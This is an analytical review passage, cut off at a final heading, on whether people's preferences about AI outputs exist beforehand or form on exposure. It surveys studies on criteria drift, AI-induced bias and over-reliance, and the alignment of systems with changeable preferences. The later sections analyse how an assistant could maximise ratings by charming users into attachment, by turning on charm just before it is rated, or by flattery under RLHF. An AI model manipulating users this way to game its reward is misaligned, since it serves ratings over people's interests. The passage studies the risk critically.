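A comparison group would be essential, because people's goals also change for reasons unrelated to AI. *Long-term Measurements* lists ageing, personality changes and changing circumstances. The follow-up to PRISM had no such group, but it covers a period of growing exposure. The share of its participants who used language models every day rose from 5% in 2023 to 32% in 2025. Even so, 92% still agreed with what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave. The only request that became significantly more common in their statements was for guidance suited to them personally, which rose from 42% to 50%, perhaps because they had found out that a chatbot could provide it.

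## Do people know what they want before they see an output?

The PRISM participants stood by what they had written about how an AI should behave in general. People who want a model to do a particular job are often less sure what a good result would look like. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira et al., 2024) describes nine industry practitioners who had this problem while evaluating a model that extracted names, such as company names, from 100 tweets. They used EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, asks the user to mark outputs as good or bad, and picks the automatic checks that best match those marks.

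The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they had to grade outputs to find out what those criteria were. Shankar and colleagues called the resulting changes criteria drift and saw two kinds, both in the same five participants. In one, participants added criteria after seeing a new type of bad output. A participant who graded some outputs before choosing any criteria found rules missing from the model's instructions, and doubted that reading the instructions alone would have revealed them all.

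The other kind was reinterpreting a criterion. Two participants at first marked an output as bad if any name the model extracted was not a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most of the names be proper nouns.

Even participants who graded first changed their criteria as they graded more outputs, and some went back to change earlier marks. Another participant twice marked an output as bad only to be consistent with earlier marks, without thinking it was bad. Having this person grade the same items again might have produced very stable labels that hid the change of mind.

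### Why intent might be unformed

These were experienced people with a fairly dull task, so it seems unlikely that they hadn't tried. A more plausible explanation is that a request settles only a few of the things that make one output better than another. In *DiscoverLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson. The first draft seems wrong, and the user suggests "maybe a unique tone?" but doesn't know what kind when the model asks. The user finds an emotional draft too much and a toned-down one too distant, and realises only after several more attempts that the essay should be personally revealing but emotionally restrained.

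Kim and colleagues draw on research on design and writing, which has found that people often work out what they need by making versions and looking at them. If this is right, an annotator choosing between the first two drafts on the user's behalf could read them as carefully as possible and still not know which one served the user's intent.

Later work supports the idea that people recognise things they want but would not have requested. In *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026), 16 people revised drafts with sliders. For each prompt, the system generated several versions, found the main ways their style differed, and gave each difference a labelled slider. The writers found the sliders useful, but all except one doubted that they would have thought of those changes when writing a prompt.

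It is less clear whether people's criteria eventually settle. Shankar and colleagues suspect that more time would not be enough, because participants were adapting their criteria to whatever the model produced. They compare this to a court, where new cases keep testing what a standard means. They could not check their suspicion because their sessions lasted about an hour.

Some evidence against them comes from *Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Chen and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team. Eight experts in fields such as medicine and law used a system that drafted criteria and scored records. Five of them added one or two criteria. An emergency surgeon, for example, added "Age" because blood loss is more dangerous for children. The experts rarely changed the criteria after a first inspection.

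The experts did keep changing how much weight each criterion got. One asked the system to give less weight to the number of examples in an essay and more to persuasive reasoning. So people may settle on which qualities matter well before they settle on how to weigh them against each other, and a choice between two outputs often depends on those weights. The experts also worked for only 35 to 40 minutes and started from criteria that the system had already derived from the records, so the list may have settled quickly because it was nearly complete at the start.

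### A model of growing intent

DiscoverLLM is a method for training language models to help users form their intent, and it comes with a formal model of how that happens. Let I_t be the set of requirements that a user has in mind at turn t of a conversation. Let R(I_t) be the possible refinements, which the user has not thought of but would adopt if something brought them up. After each reply from the model,

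I_(t+1) = I_t ∪ {refinements in R(I_t) that the reply asks about or shows}

The symbol ∪ means that the two sets are combined. Requirements are never dropped, so the set can only grow or stay the same.

Suppose a user asks for a poem that includes an animal, and the model writes one about a dog. The user sees the dog and realises that they want the animal to be a pet. They can now discover more specific preferences, such as for a cat or an indoor setting, but they can't ask for a cat yet because they don't know they want one. If the model asks what type of pet they want, the most they can say is "maybe another type of pet?" A poem about a cat would let them recognise that they wanted a cat.

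Kim and colleagues also count near misses. Each one adds 0.25 toward a threshold, which they draw at random between 0 and 1 for each requirement. If the threshold for "cat" is 0.4, a dog and then a rabbit give the user a vague sense of wanting something different. Two more near misses turn this into a definite wish for a cat.

### What simulated users can prove

To train and test models, Kim and colleagues needed users whose hidden requirements they knew. They took existing stories, articles and drawings and had a language model list the features of each, then make those features progressively vaguer. This gave about 27 requirements per item, arranged in trees that ran, for example, from "animal" to "pet" to "cat". Another language model played a user who began with only a few of the vaguest requirements and had five turns to uncover the rest.

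The main score was the share of hidden requirements that a model uncovered, excluding those that every model or no model uncovered. On stories, the open model Qwen3-8B scored 35.2%, or 39.0% when instructed to help users discover what they wanted. Training raised the score to 45.2%. But the best trained version of a second model, Llama, did no better on articles than the original (49.0% against 49.1%).

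Asking questions often failed to help simulated users discover what they wanted. When the researchers instructed Llama to support discovery, it mostly asked clarifying questions, and its score on drawings fell from 45.6% to 40.0%. This is partly because the simulation's rules prevent users from naming a requirement they haven't discovered. A real person asked "What type of pet?" might think for a moment and say "a cat".

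A more basic limit of the simulation as evidence about people is that every simulated user has a complete set of requirements from the start and just can't see most of it. The hidden trees already determine which of two poems is better, so strictly speaking, none of these users has an unformed intent. They resemble people who discover their preferences rather than construct them. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that a model would have more influence over someone who began with no direction. The simulation can test whether a training method efficiently uncovers hidden requirements, but not whether real users have them.

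The researchers therefore also tested the system on 75 people, who each wrote a story, poem or personal essay with one of three models. Of those who used the trained model, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the ordinary model and 72% for the one with the extra instruction. If the groups were equal in size, those percentages represent 21, 20 and 18 people out of 25, a difference of one person between the trained and ordinary models.

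Some participants said the trained model "anticipated what I was thinking" or "knew my needs". They may be right, but a feeling of recognition is weak evidence that the need existed before they saw the output. In the choice blindness experiments, people who missed a swap gave sincere reasons for choices they had never made.

The conversations also mostly matched the assumption that requirements only accumulate. Just four of the 75 contained a reversal, such as asking for free verse and later wanting the poem to rhyme. The rarity of reversals is consistent with a vague intent becoming more specific, but it is equally consistent with people having no view about rhyme and going along with whatever the model wrote.

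### Different aims, different choices

People might also seem unsure of what they want because the question leaves out what the output is for. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested how much the purpose matters for personal questions such as "Should I do a PhD?" They call a reply oracular if it gives the user a decision, an interpretation or words to say. A less oracular reply might offer facts about PhD programmes or encourage the user to reflect.

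In their preference study, 198 people each compared ten pairs of replies. Each pair contained an oracular reply from an ordinary model and a reply from a version trained to be less oracular. The researchers randomly assigned each person to choose either the reply they would prefer or the reply they would prefer if they wanted to reason about the situation themselves and develop their own interpretation.

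| Question | Chose the less oracular reply | Different from 50%? |
|---|---|---|
| Which would you prefer? | 46% | Yes (p = 0.02) |
| Which would you prefer if you wanted to reason for yourself? | 53.1% | No (p = 0.13) |

The groups differed by 7.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 12.9), a shift of about 0.3 on the Bradley–Terry scale. The aim therefore mattered, but the result doesn't show that most people prefer less oracular replies when they want to think for themselves.

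The study also doesn't show that participants' intent was unformed. Someone who takes the motorway when they are late and the coast road on holiday has settled preferences about roads. If a researcher asks which road is better without mentioning the occasion, the person has to assume one. The first group in this study may have done the same by assuming that a person who asks for advice wants an answer. Nobody chose under both aims, so the study can't show whether any individual's choice depended on the aim. Participants were also judging replies to other people's questions, so they had less reason to have an intent of their own.

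People with unformed intent, by contrast, would be unable to say which aim they had, or would choose inconsistently even after the researcher set one. The second group's result, close to 50%, could come from such inconsistency or from people with firm but opposite views about which replies help a person to think. Asking everyone about the same pairs again, under the same aim, would distinguish these explanations.

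Other research suggests that people don't always have an aim in mind when they type a request. Cheng and colleagues analysed the chat histories of 52 volunteers and found that, among requests about personal and subjective matters, the most common kind asked the model to decide something. Yet only six volunteers said they would rather have an AI lean toward telling them what to do than toward helping them reach their own conclusion. One volunteer planned to think more before asking, because "Right now I just type what comes to my head".

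These volunteers may have had a lasting wish to think for themselves that didn't show in their requests. But they answered just after reading a report that sorted those requests under the headings "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself". The second heading sounds more admirable, and some volunteers may have adopted it as an aim only after reading it.

### Are new criteria just reactions to the outputs?

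The main objection to treating criteria drift as evidence of unformed intent is that the new criteria may reflect the outputs more than the person. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) raise this objection about their own experiment in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*. In 2024, they asked five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten people who had used such services to write criteria for a model's answers. Participants first wrote criteria after reading only the prompt, such as a request for advice on losing weight. They then saw three answers from different models and could revise or add to their criteria.

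Participants wrote or revised about as many criteria after seeing the answers as they had written before. Many of the later criteria addressed faults in the answers. After one answer recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling, which the researchers describe as potentially harmful, a dietitian added a rule against both. Other criteria asked for something an answer had done well. When an answer opened by saying that a cereal was a poor choice, a dietitian added that answers should say right away whether a food is ideal. Experts who had first focused on technical accuracy began to ask for bulleted lists and encouragement after seeing answers that had them.

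Szymanski and colleagues compare basing rules on the outputs someone has seen to overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of its training examples and does badly on new ones. Someone who sees three answers with bulleted lists may write a rule about bulleted lists that they would not have wanted if they had instead seen three good answers in plain prose.

The experiment can't show how often this happened, because everyone with the same task saw the same three answers. It also had no group that reconsidered its criteria without seeing any answers. The researchers invited participants to revise their criteria and gave them about 15 more minutes, so participants would probably have added some anyway.

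The answers alone did not determine the criteria, however. After reading them, one dietitian wrote that answers should avoid the term "glycemic index", while a language model doing the same exercise wrote that they should explain how refined grains relate to glycemic index. A reaction to an output depends partly on the person, and possibly on goals they had not written down.

### Absent and unarticulated goals

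A new criterion can appear for at least three reasons, and only one of them involves a goal that did not exist before.

| Why the criterion is new | Example | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| The goal was hard to put into words | A writer dislikes a draft's tone but cannot name the problem | Choices follow the goal from the start, before the person can state it |
| An existing goal met an unforeseen case | A dietitian bans a diet after an answer recommends it | The person gives the same verdict if someone merely describes the case |
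| The goal did not exist | A person with no view on rhyme comes to want it after reading a rhyming poem | Early choices are inconsistent, and the final goal depends on which outputs the person saw |

Many recorded cases of criteria drift seem to involve goals that people already had. The dietitian who added a ban on the paleo diet and carb cycling already had a rule against ketogenic diets and intermittent fasting, so the new ban probably extended an old goal to diets the dietitian had not thought to list. The five dietitians wrote no criteria about whether advice was easy to understand until they saw the answers, and then wrote an average of 4.2 each. They almost certainly cared about this before, and probably took it for granted.

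In the EvalGen study, two participants had a rule against hashtags in the output but meant different things by it. For a tweet containing #Nike, one wanted the model to return "Nike" without the symbol, while the other didn't want the name at all. The second participant could state the rule precisely only after grading several outputs, so Shankar and colleagues note that this could also count as criteria drift. Their paper doesn't show whether the participant had wanted the name left out all along.

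The relaxed rule about proper nouns may be a different kind of change. The two participants could have lowered their standard to what the model could do while still preferring a perfect output. If so, only their threshold for an acceptable output changed, as it did for the Chatbot Arena voters, though theirs rose. Asking the participants to choose between a flawless output and a mostly correct one would have tested this.

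Any of the three explanations could also be right for DimSteer's sliders, where 15 of 16 writers said they would not have thought to request a change. Mallavarapu and Gu report that a slider gave some writers a better label for a vague intention, while others found a way of describing the text that they said they could not have named beforehand. The first group already had a goal, and the second may have had one too, since people can care about a quality they can't name.

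People are most likely to have lacked a goal beforehand when their criterion copies a feature of the outputs, such as the dietitian's wish for a verdict in the opening line. The overfitting objection is also most plausible in these cases, but it counts against unformed intent less than it first seems to, because we would expect people without a goal to form one influenced by the outputs they saw. The test is whether they keep that goal when they see different outputs.

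### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have given people the same task, shown them different outputs and compared the criteria they ended up with. Researchers could run one without much difficulty. They could ask 600 people to write criteria, from a description alone, for how a chatbot should reply to someone who has just lost a job. A random third would then grade sympathetic replies, some good and some bad, another third would grade practical replies of similarly mixed quality, and the rest would spend the same time reconsidering their criteria without seeing any replies.

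Everyone would revise their criteria, but comparing the written lists would not be enough. People who never saw an answer that recommended the paleo diet would not think to ban such advice, even if they would have rejected it at once. The researchers should also have everyone choose between the same new pairs of replies, each with one sympathetic and one practical reply of similar quality. The group that saw no replies would show how much criteria change through second thoughts alone.

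The first two groups would then swap, so that each had seen both sets, and choose between another batch of pairs. In DiscoverLLM's simulation, two users with the same hidden requirements would end up with the same preferences once they had seen enough outputs, whatever the order. Real people whose goal was merely hard to express should also end up with similar preferences. Suppose that after the first round, 60% of those who started with sympathetic replies prefer sympathetic replies, compared with 40% of those who started with practical ones. If both groups are near 50% after the swap, the first outputs had only a temporary influence.

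If the groups instead stay at 57% and 43%, the outputs that people happened to see first partly determined what they wanted. With 200 people in each group, this gap would be 2.8 times its standard error, so chance would rarely produce it. A follow-up some weeks later would show whether the difference was more than a lingering anchoring effect. The gap could also reverse, with each group preferring the kind of reply it had seen most recently. That would suggest that the outputs had changed people's answers without giving them a goal of their own.

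## Could faulty evaluation alone explain the shifts?

People might know what they want all along but misjudge which output provides it. For example, an annotator who wants a newly unemployed person to feel less alone can still misjudge which of two replies would do that. A model's suggestion could make this mistake more likely.

The best argument that faulty evaluation alone could explain the shifts comes from tasks with a right answer. Someone judging whether a sentence is true aims to answer correctly, and seeing an AI's verdict doesn't change that aim. If their answers move toward the AI's even when it is wrong, exposure can shift answers through error alone. A shift on a question of taste or values would then not be enough to show that people had no aim beforehand.

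### A biased AI and sad faces

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were more happy or more sad on average. The faces were blends of happy and sad expressions, so the researchers knew the correct answer, and exactly half of the sets were sadder. A first group of 50 people had a slight bias, answering "more sad" 53% of the time.

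The researchers trained an image classifier on this group's answers, and it labeled 65% of new arrays sad. It exaggerated the bias because the answers were also noisy, with only 63% correct. When the researchers instead trained it on random labels, 53% of which were "sad", the classifier labeled every array sad. If nothing in the pictures predicts the labels, a classifier matches the most labels by always choosing the more common one.

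Another 50 people judged 150 arrays alone. They also leaned slightly toward "sad" at first (52%), but the lean soon disappeared, and they averaged 49.9%. For the next 300 arrays, they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and could change their own. They changed it on 33% of the trials where the AI disagreed and 0.3% of those where it agreed.

Changing an answer wasn't necessarily a mistake, because the classifier was probably right in a little over half of the disagreements. It was right about 66% of arrays, slightly more often than the first group of people. The answers people gave before seeing the AI's response to an array are better evidence of error. The share of these that were "sad" rose from 50.7% in the first of six blocks to 61.4% in the last, although half of the arrays were still happier. People had picked up the AI's bias and were applying it to new faces. They may have begun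 to see the faces as sadder, or to need less sadness before answering "sad."

People who saw other people's answers changed their own on only 11% of disagreements and did not become more biased. But those answers were less biased than the AI's, and people may also trust an AI more than they trust a stranger. To separate the two explanations, the researchers misled two more groups about where the answers came from.

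| Source of the answers | What people were told | Changed their answer after a disagreement | "Sad" answers, first block to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 32.7% | 50.7% to 61.4% |
| AI | Human | 16.8% | 50.5% to 55.3% |
| Humans | AI | 31.8% | 49.0% to 54.6% |
| Humans | Human | 11.3% | No clear change |

People yielded to the same human answers almost three times as often when they thought the answers came from an AI rather than another participant. In the experiment with New York conversations, labeling suggestions "from AI" made little difference, but that experiment compared them with unattributed suggestions, not ones credited to another participant. It is rational, as Glickman and Sharot point out, to learn from an AI if you believe it is better at the task, so people can pick up a bias without being careless.

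Participants may also not have noticed how much the AI influenced them. In a second experiment, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were heading right, and one algorithm overstated the figure by about 25 points. When people worked only with that algorithm, their estimates rose by about 5 points. An accurate algorithm made people more accurate. When people worked with both, the algorithms affected them equally, but they thought the accurate one had influenced them more. Participants in the face and dot experiments could earn performance bonuses, so they had a reason to try to be right.

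People gave all of these answers while the AI was still taking part, and the researchers leave open whether the bias lasts. A third experiment tested people after the exposure had ended. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, then saw pictures of financial managers from the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men. When they chose again without the pictures, they picked white men 38% of the time, up from 32%. In a control group that saw abstract patterns, the share went from 28% to 27%. The bias therefore outlasted the pictures, but the experiment did not test people again weeks later.

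### Checking facts with an AI's help

Fact-checking is closer to what annotators do for language models. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked raters to check sentences from replies by Google's Gemini. Specially trained raters had already established which sentences were accurate. Some participants worked alone, while others saw different parts of a fact-checking AI's output. The main comparison covers 280 sentences on which the AI had low confidence and was right only 60.5% of the time.

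| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% |

The last figure follows from the raters' overall accuracy with that display, which was 69.8%:

(0.698 − 0.605 × 0.86) / 0.395 ≈ 0.45

Seeing the AI's reasoning and verdict therefore moved raters toward the AI's answer by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong, raising accuracy by about 15 points when it was right and lowering it by about 16 when it was wrong. The reasoning seems to account for much of this effect. The paper's regression implies that when raters saw only a verdict and a confidence score, their accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong fell only to about 53%.

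Error alone can evidently produce a shift at least as large as the minimum found with the New York annotators' subjective labels. Those annotators applied GPT-4's labels at least 11 percentage points more often when they saw them, and the shifts here were 15 or 16 points. Both figures describe how much more often individuals gave the AI's answer after seeing it, so a rough comparison is fair. The 33% from the face experiment is not comparable because it counts only changes after a disagreement. Nor are the shifts in opinion after co-writing, which researchers measured in standard deviations.

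Raters who saw only search results and quotations did better when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong. The faulty-evaluation account predicts this result, since people with a fixed aim should do better when they get useful material without a misleading conclusion.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues found a weaker version of the same pattern in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026). They gave people difficult questions on which GPT-5-mini had low confidence, along with its two most likely answers and a brief explanation of each. This help raised accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the AI had answered correctly and by 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance.

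Xu and colleagues interpret the difference as over-reliance, but unlike the fact-checkers, their participants did not become less accurate when the AI was wrong. Even people who used the advice sensibly would gain less from worse advice. A better sign of faulty evaluation is that participants tended to anchor on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

In a reasoning task in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people were more accurate when they saw the AI's prediction. Adding an explanation made them more confident but no more accurate. The New York annotators also felt more confident with suggestions, so their confidence is not good evidence that the suggestions helped them see what they really thought.

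### Why warnings and payment can fail

Warnings and payment for accuracy can reduce a shift only if people notice the error and can correct it, and the fact-checking study suggests they often don't. Jain and colleagues told raters in several places that the AI's output could be misleading, yet raters still followed its wrong verdicts. Everyone with AI help saw these warnings, so we don't know how much the warnings helped.

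The researchers also offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they reached 80% accuracy. Among raters without AI help, accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong was 67% with the bonus offer and 61% without it, so the money probably made people try harder. But among raters offered the bonus, those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did much worse on those sentences than those without help.

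Practice did not solve the problem either. In a later round with the same pool of raters, unaided accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences rose from 75% to 83%. But showing them the AI's evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence now lowered their overall accuracy on the difficult sentences. More skilled raters had less to gain from the AI, but it could still mislead them.

Warnings, payment and practice all left a large error here, even though the aim of the questions was clear. The failure of warnings in the co-writing experiments is therefore weak evidence that people had no opinion to return to.

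### Essays in someone else's voice

People who notice that an output doesn't match what they wanted must have had something to compare it with. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, looked for such mismatches by asking 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They gave 55 randomly chosen participants access to GPT-4o mini, to use as they liked. Of these, 28 used it lightly or not at all, and the other 27 had it write much of the essay.

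Heavy users' essays were 68.9% more likely to be neutral on the question than essays by people without access. This is a relative increase, so if 30% of the unaided essays had been neutral, the figure for heavy users would be about 51%. The researchers conclude that the model's essays failed to convey what users actually thought. That may be true, but the questionnaires did not measure participants' views on money and happiness before they wrote. People also chose how much to use the model, and those without a strong view may have been more willing to let it write for them. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who did not would have avoided this self-selection problem.

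Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice. To judge the voice, they probably needed some idea of how they normally write, which counts against the view that people have no standards until an output supplies them. However, they could have had a standard for style without an opinion about money. They also knew that the model had written much of the text, so they may have inferred that it wasn't in their voice without comparing it with anything. Asking them to pick out their own style from unlabelled essays would have tested this.

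Heavy users were nevertheless as satisfied with their essays as people who wrote alone. A user could have been satisfied because they had no opinion on the topic or because the essay had persuaded them. Someone with a firm opinion could also have been satisfied with an essay that misstated it, if they mainly wanted to earn the $8 fee. That person's evaluation wouldn't have been faulty, because the essay did what they needed it to do.

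An error is easier to identify when the writer's position is already on record. Abdulhai and colleagues also had models edit 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021. One student had argued that America might not be ready for the cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". A Claude model asked to revise the grammar wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the student's reason. A student who approved this edit as a grammar correction would clearly have been mistaken. The study shows that models can distort a writer's meaning, but no students reviewed the edits, so it doesn't show how often writers would miss the distortion.

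### When no answer is correct

Errors on factual tasks show that bias alone can produce a shift, but it may not be the whole cause of shifts on questions with no correct answer, where people may also be forming a preference as they answer.

A study of stereotypes shows how hard it can be to tell the two apart. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) asked 782 people across four experiments for their first impressions of strangers in photographs. Participants chose character traits from a list, first alone and then, for new faces, with advice they believed came from an AI. The researchers already had ratings of how strongly people associate each trait with men or women.

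Without advice, participants tended to choose stereotypically male traits for men and female ones for women. Advice that followed the stereotypes strengthened this tendency, and advice that went against them reversed it. In the second experiment, when the advice followed the stereotypes, participants' choices leaned toward them 46% as strongly as the advice did. When the advice went against the stereotypes, participants' choices leaned against them 29% as strongly as the advice did.

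Allan and colleagues conclude that advice which challenges stereotypes carries over less well. But an equally strong push in both directions would give the same result if people already had a small bias:

push + starting bias = 46%

push − starting bias = 29%

The solution is a push of 37.5% and a starting bias of 8.5%. These numbers fit equally well whether people already had a leaning and the advice biased their answers, or they formed each impression on the spot with both familiar stereotypes and the recommended traits in mind. The advice stayed on the screen while people chose, and there was no later test without it.

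The face experiment avoids this ambiguity only because the researchers knew how the faces had been blended. A participant who can't tell which answer is right because an array is so close to the midpoint will answer inconsistently and be easy to sway, as would an annotator with no preference between two replies. Because we know the blend, we can tell that the participant has made a mistake. To tell whether the annotator has, we would need some other standard, such as a purpose written down in advance or the annotator's own judgment after careful thought. That judgment can't serve as the standard if it changes depending on which reply the annotator saw first.

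The factual experiments also made evaluation unusually hard. People saw the faces for half a second, and the fact-checkers' main results come from sentences that were hard even for the AI. An annotator who compares two short replies can read both in full. The annotator's mistakes would often be about how the replies would affect someone or how much each quality matters, and the experiments on faces and facts don't measure how common those mistakes are.

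Defenders of the faulty-evaluation account also need to say what would count against it, because they could explain any shift by claiming that people had a settled aim and failed to serve it. Researchers could test the account by asking annotators how comforting and how practical each reply is, and separately how much each quality matters for someone who has just lost a job. If a suggestion in favour of the practical reply changed only the ratings of the replies, faulty evaluation would be a good explanation, although the suggestion might also have pointed out something useful. If it changed how much people said practicality matters, and the change remained after they had corrected their mistakes about the replies, faulty evaluation could not be the whole explanation.

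## Which preferences should a model be trained on if exposure changes them?

Developers have to choose which ratings to train a model on, even when they can't tell whether exposure has changed people's preferences or only their answers. Suppose a user rates a warm assistant 80 out of 100 and a plain one 70 on the first day, then rates them 66 and 72 after a month with both. Developers who train on the first ratings will make their assistant warm, while those who train on the later ones will make it plain. Warm chatbots also lost most of their early lead in the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, though each participant used only one version.

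Developers could instead ask what the user wanted before trying either assistant. Neither assistant has influenced that answer, but people guess badly about chatbots they haven't used. If developers count each day's rating for that day, they respect how the user feels at the time, but what the assistant does today can change tomorrow's rating. The user knows most after a month, but may also have become attached to the assistant.

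That leaves informed reflection, meaning what the user would want after trying both assistants, learning how each had affected them, and taking time to think. It sounds like the best standard, but nobody can observe it directly, and someone has to decide what counts as informed.

### A decision process with changing preferences

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) puts this problem into mathematical form. It starts from the Markov decision process, the standard model of a system that learns from rewards. At each step, the system takes an action a in state s, which leads with some probability to a new state s′ and earns a reward R(s, a, s′). The system looks for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns the most total reward under a reward function R that never changes.

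Carroll and colleagues add a variable θ for the person's "cognitive state", which affects how they rate things:

chance of the next state and the next θ = T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

reward = R_θ(s, a, s′)

The first line allows the system's action to change the person as well as the world. The second allows the same action to earn different rewards depending on the person's condition, just as the warm assistant earned different rewards on the first day and a month later. To measure influence, they compare how θ develops with how it would have developed if the system had done nothing.

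θ covers beliefs and moods as well as tastes, because methods for learning rewards from people's choices can't reliably separate them. The model therefore treats a user who has found out that the assistant's sympathy is an act much like one who has stopped caring about sympathy.

### When changing the user pays better than serving the user

A small example in the paper's appendix shows how this can go wrong. It has no story attached, so imagine an assistant that can give either useful replies or charming ones. A charming reply leaves the user attached to the assistant, and a useful reply leaves them unattached. The user rates replies like this:

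| User's condition | Useful reply | Charming reply |
|---|---|---|
| Unattached | 5 | 0 |
| Attached | 25 | 20 |

The user prefers useful replies by five points in either condition, but an attached user rates everything 20 points higher. Over ten replies to a user who starts out unattached, an assistant that is always useful earns

10 × 5 = 50

If it gives nine charming replies and then a useful one, it earns

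0 + (8 × 20) + 25 = 185

A system that maximises the total of these ratings will therefore charm the user, who would have preferred a useful reply every time.

Waiting until the end makes this worse. Suppose the user rates all ten replies afterwards, in whatever condition the last reply left them. The best policy is then nine useful replies followed by a charming one, for a total of

(9 × 25) + 20 = 245

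The assistant serves the user well and turns on the charm just before the rating.

Arguing that the charm is worth it because the attached user is happier assumes that 20 points from an attached user mean the same as 20 points from an unattached one. Carroll and colleagues doubt that such comparisons are safe. An unattached user who could see the change coming might rate charm at −1,000 to prevent it. The attached user could respond with +1,000, and the model provides no way to decide which rating to believe.

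Carroll and colleagues used numbers that seemed plausible in their examples, not measured ones. The examples prove such failures are possible but can't show how common they are.

### Eight definitions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in which of a person's preferences they use to rate each step.

| Objective | Preferences that count | Main problem |
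|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Those the person starts with | Locks in early preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Leaves no credit for helping people improve on them |
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each step | Pays the system to make people easier to please |
| Myopic reward | Those the person has now, for the next step only | Ignores later costs |
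| Final reward | Those the person ends with | Gives the system the most freedom to influence people |
| Privileged reward | A set the designers consider correct, such as informed preferences | Requires the designers to know which set is correct |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those at each step, if they develop as they would have without the system | Often permits little besides inaction |
| ParetoUD | All of them, none of which may rate the result worse than inaction | Often permits only inaction |

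Training a system on people's initial preferences doesn't guarantee that it will leave them as they are. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that serves his initial ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he becomes.

Pareto-unambiguous desirability, the last objective in the table, does allow some useful change. Carroll and colleagues describe someone who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Whichever they became, they would be glad not to have stayed undecided, so the assistant may encourage either career. But the result depends heavily on which default counts as inaction. If the default is the plain assistant, the user's later ratings rule out a switch to the warm one, while if the default is the warm assistant, the first-day ratings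 rule out a switch to the plain one. If the default is no assistant, and the user would always rather have either than neither, the rule allows both and gives no basis for choosing between them.

There may be no better formula, as Carroll and colleagues show with two cases that have identical ratings. In one, an app can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and in the other, an app can nudge Diana to exercise when she is tired. Before being influenced, both rate the app's influence at −100 and inaction at 10. Afterwards, they rate influence at 100 and inaction at −100. Many people would approve of the exercise and not the conspiracy theories, but a rule that uses only these ratings has to treat the two cases alike. Carroll and colleagues grant that a fuller description might distinguish them, for example by recording whether the app deceived anyone, but somebody would still have to decide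 that deception matters.

### Where RLHF fits

Which objective RLHF resembles depends on what counts as a step. If each word is a step, RLHF resembles the final reward, because annotators judge a reply after reading all of it. By then, the reply may have won them over through flattery, an air of authority or omissions. If each reply is a step, RLHF resembles the myopic reward, because training usually optimizes only for the rating of the next reply.

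Neither comparison accounts for the annotator and the user being different people. An annotator who reads one warm reply is much like a user on the first day, and even a rating given at the end of the reply can't show what somebody will think after a month. Kirk and colleagues conclude from their trial that the short-term preferences typically used in AI training overestimate how much people will like a warm manner in the long run. They also had a model score 100 AI models released between 2023 and 2025, and found that relationship-seeking behaviour rose by almost a point a year on a 10-point scale. Training on brief impressions could have contributed, but companies may also have made their models friendlier on purpose.

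Training on longer interactions would help with behaviour that pleases at first and disappoints later, as clickbait does, but it would increase the reward for other kinds of influence. In the numerical example, an assistant that gives only one reply does best by making it useful, but charm raises the total reward once there are two or more replies. The warm versions in the trial showed both patterns, because people enjoyed them less over the month but felt sadder about parting from them. Training on ratings over a month might therefore make an assistant less warm, while training on return visits might make it warmer.

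### Limits on how a system may change people

In *Constructive Alignment*, a reply to this work, Kanwal and Tran (2026) accept that AI systems will change people's preferences and try to define acceptable ways of doing so. They consider ParetoUD too conservative and would have a system improve people's estimated well-being subject to several constraints. They also track beliefs separately from preferences, and separate what the AI does from how its designers present it. The second separation could in principle let researchers distinguish the effect of a model's response from that of a suggestion displayed beside it.

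One constraint is reflective endorsement, which limits how dissatisfied a person may be with the whole course of events when they look back. In the running example, the user might look back after a month and wish the assistant had been plainer from the start. But Kanwal and Tran judge dissatisfaction by the person's final preferences, so an assistant could also meet the constraint by changing the user until they approved. Their proposal includes limits on manipulation meant to prevent this, and it would depend heavily on how well those limits worked.

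Another constraint, inner coherence, limits conflict between a person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values. For example, a user might chat with a model every evening but believe in putting friends first. Either chatting less or caring less about friends would resolve the conflict. Kanwal and Tran clearly intend the user to chat less, but the measures of disagreement they suggest don't favour either change. They present the framework as a sketch, and someone would still have to decide how much conflict or regret to tolerate.

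### The case for ordinary preference data

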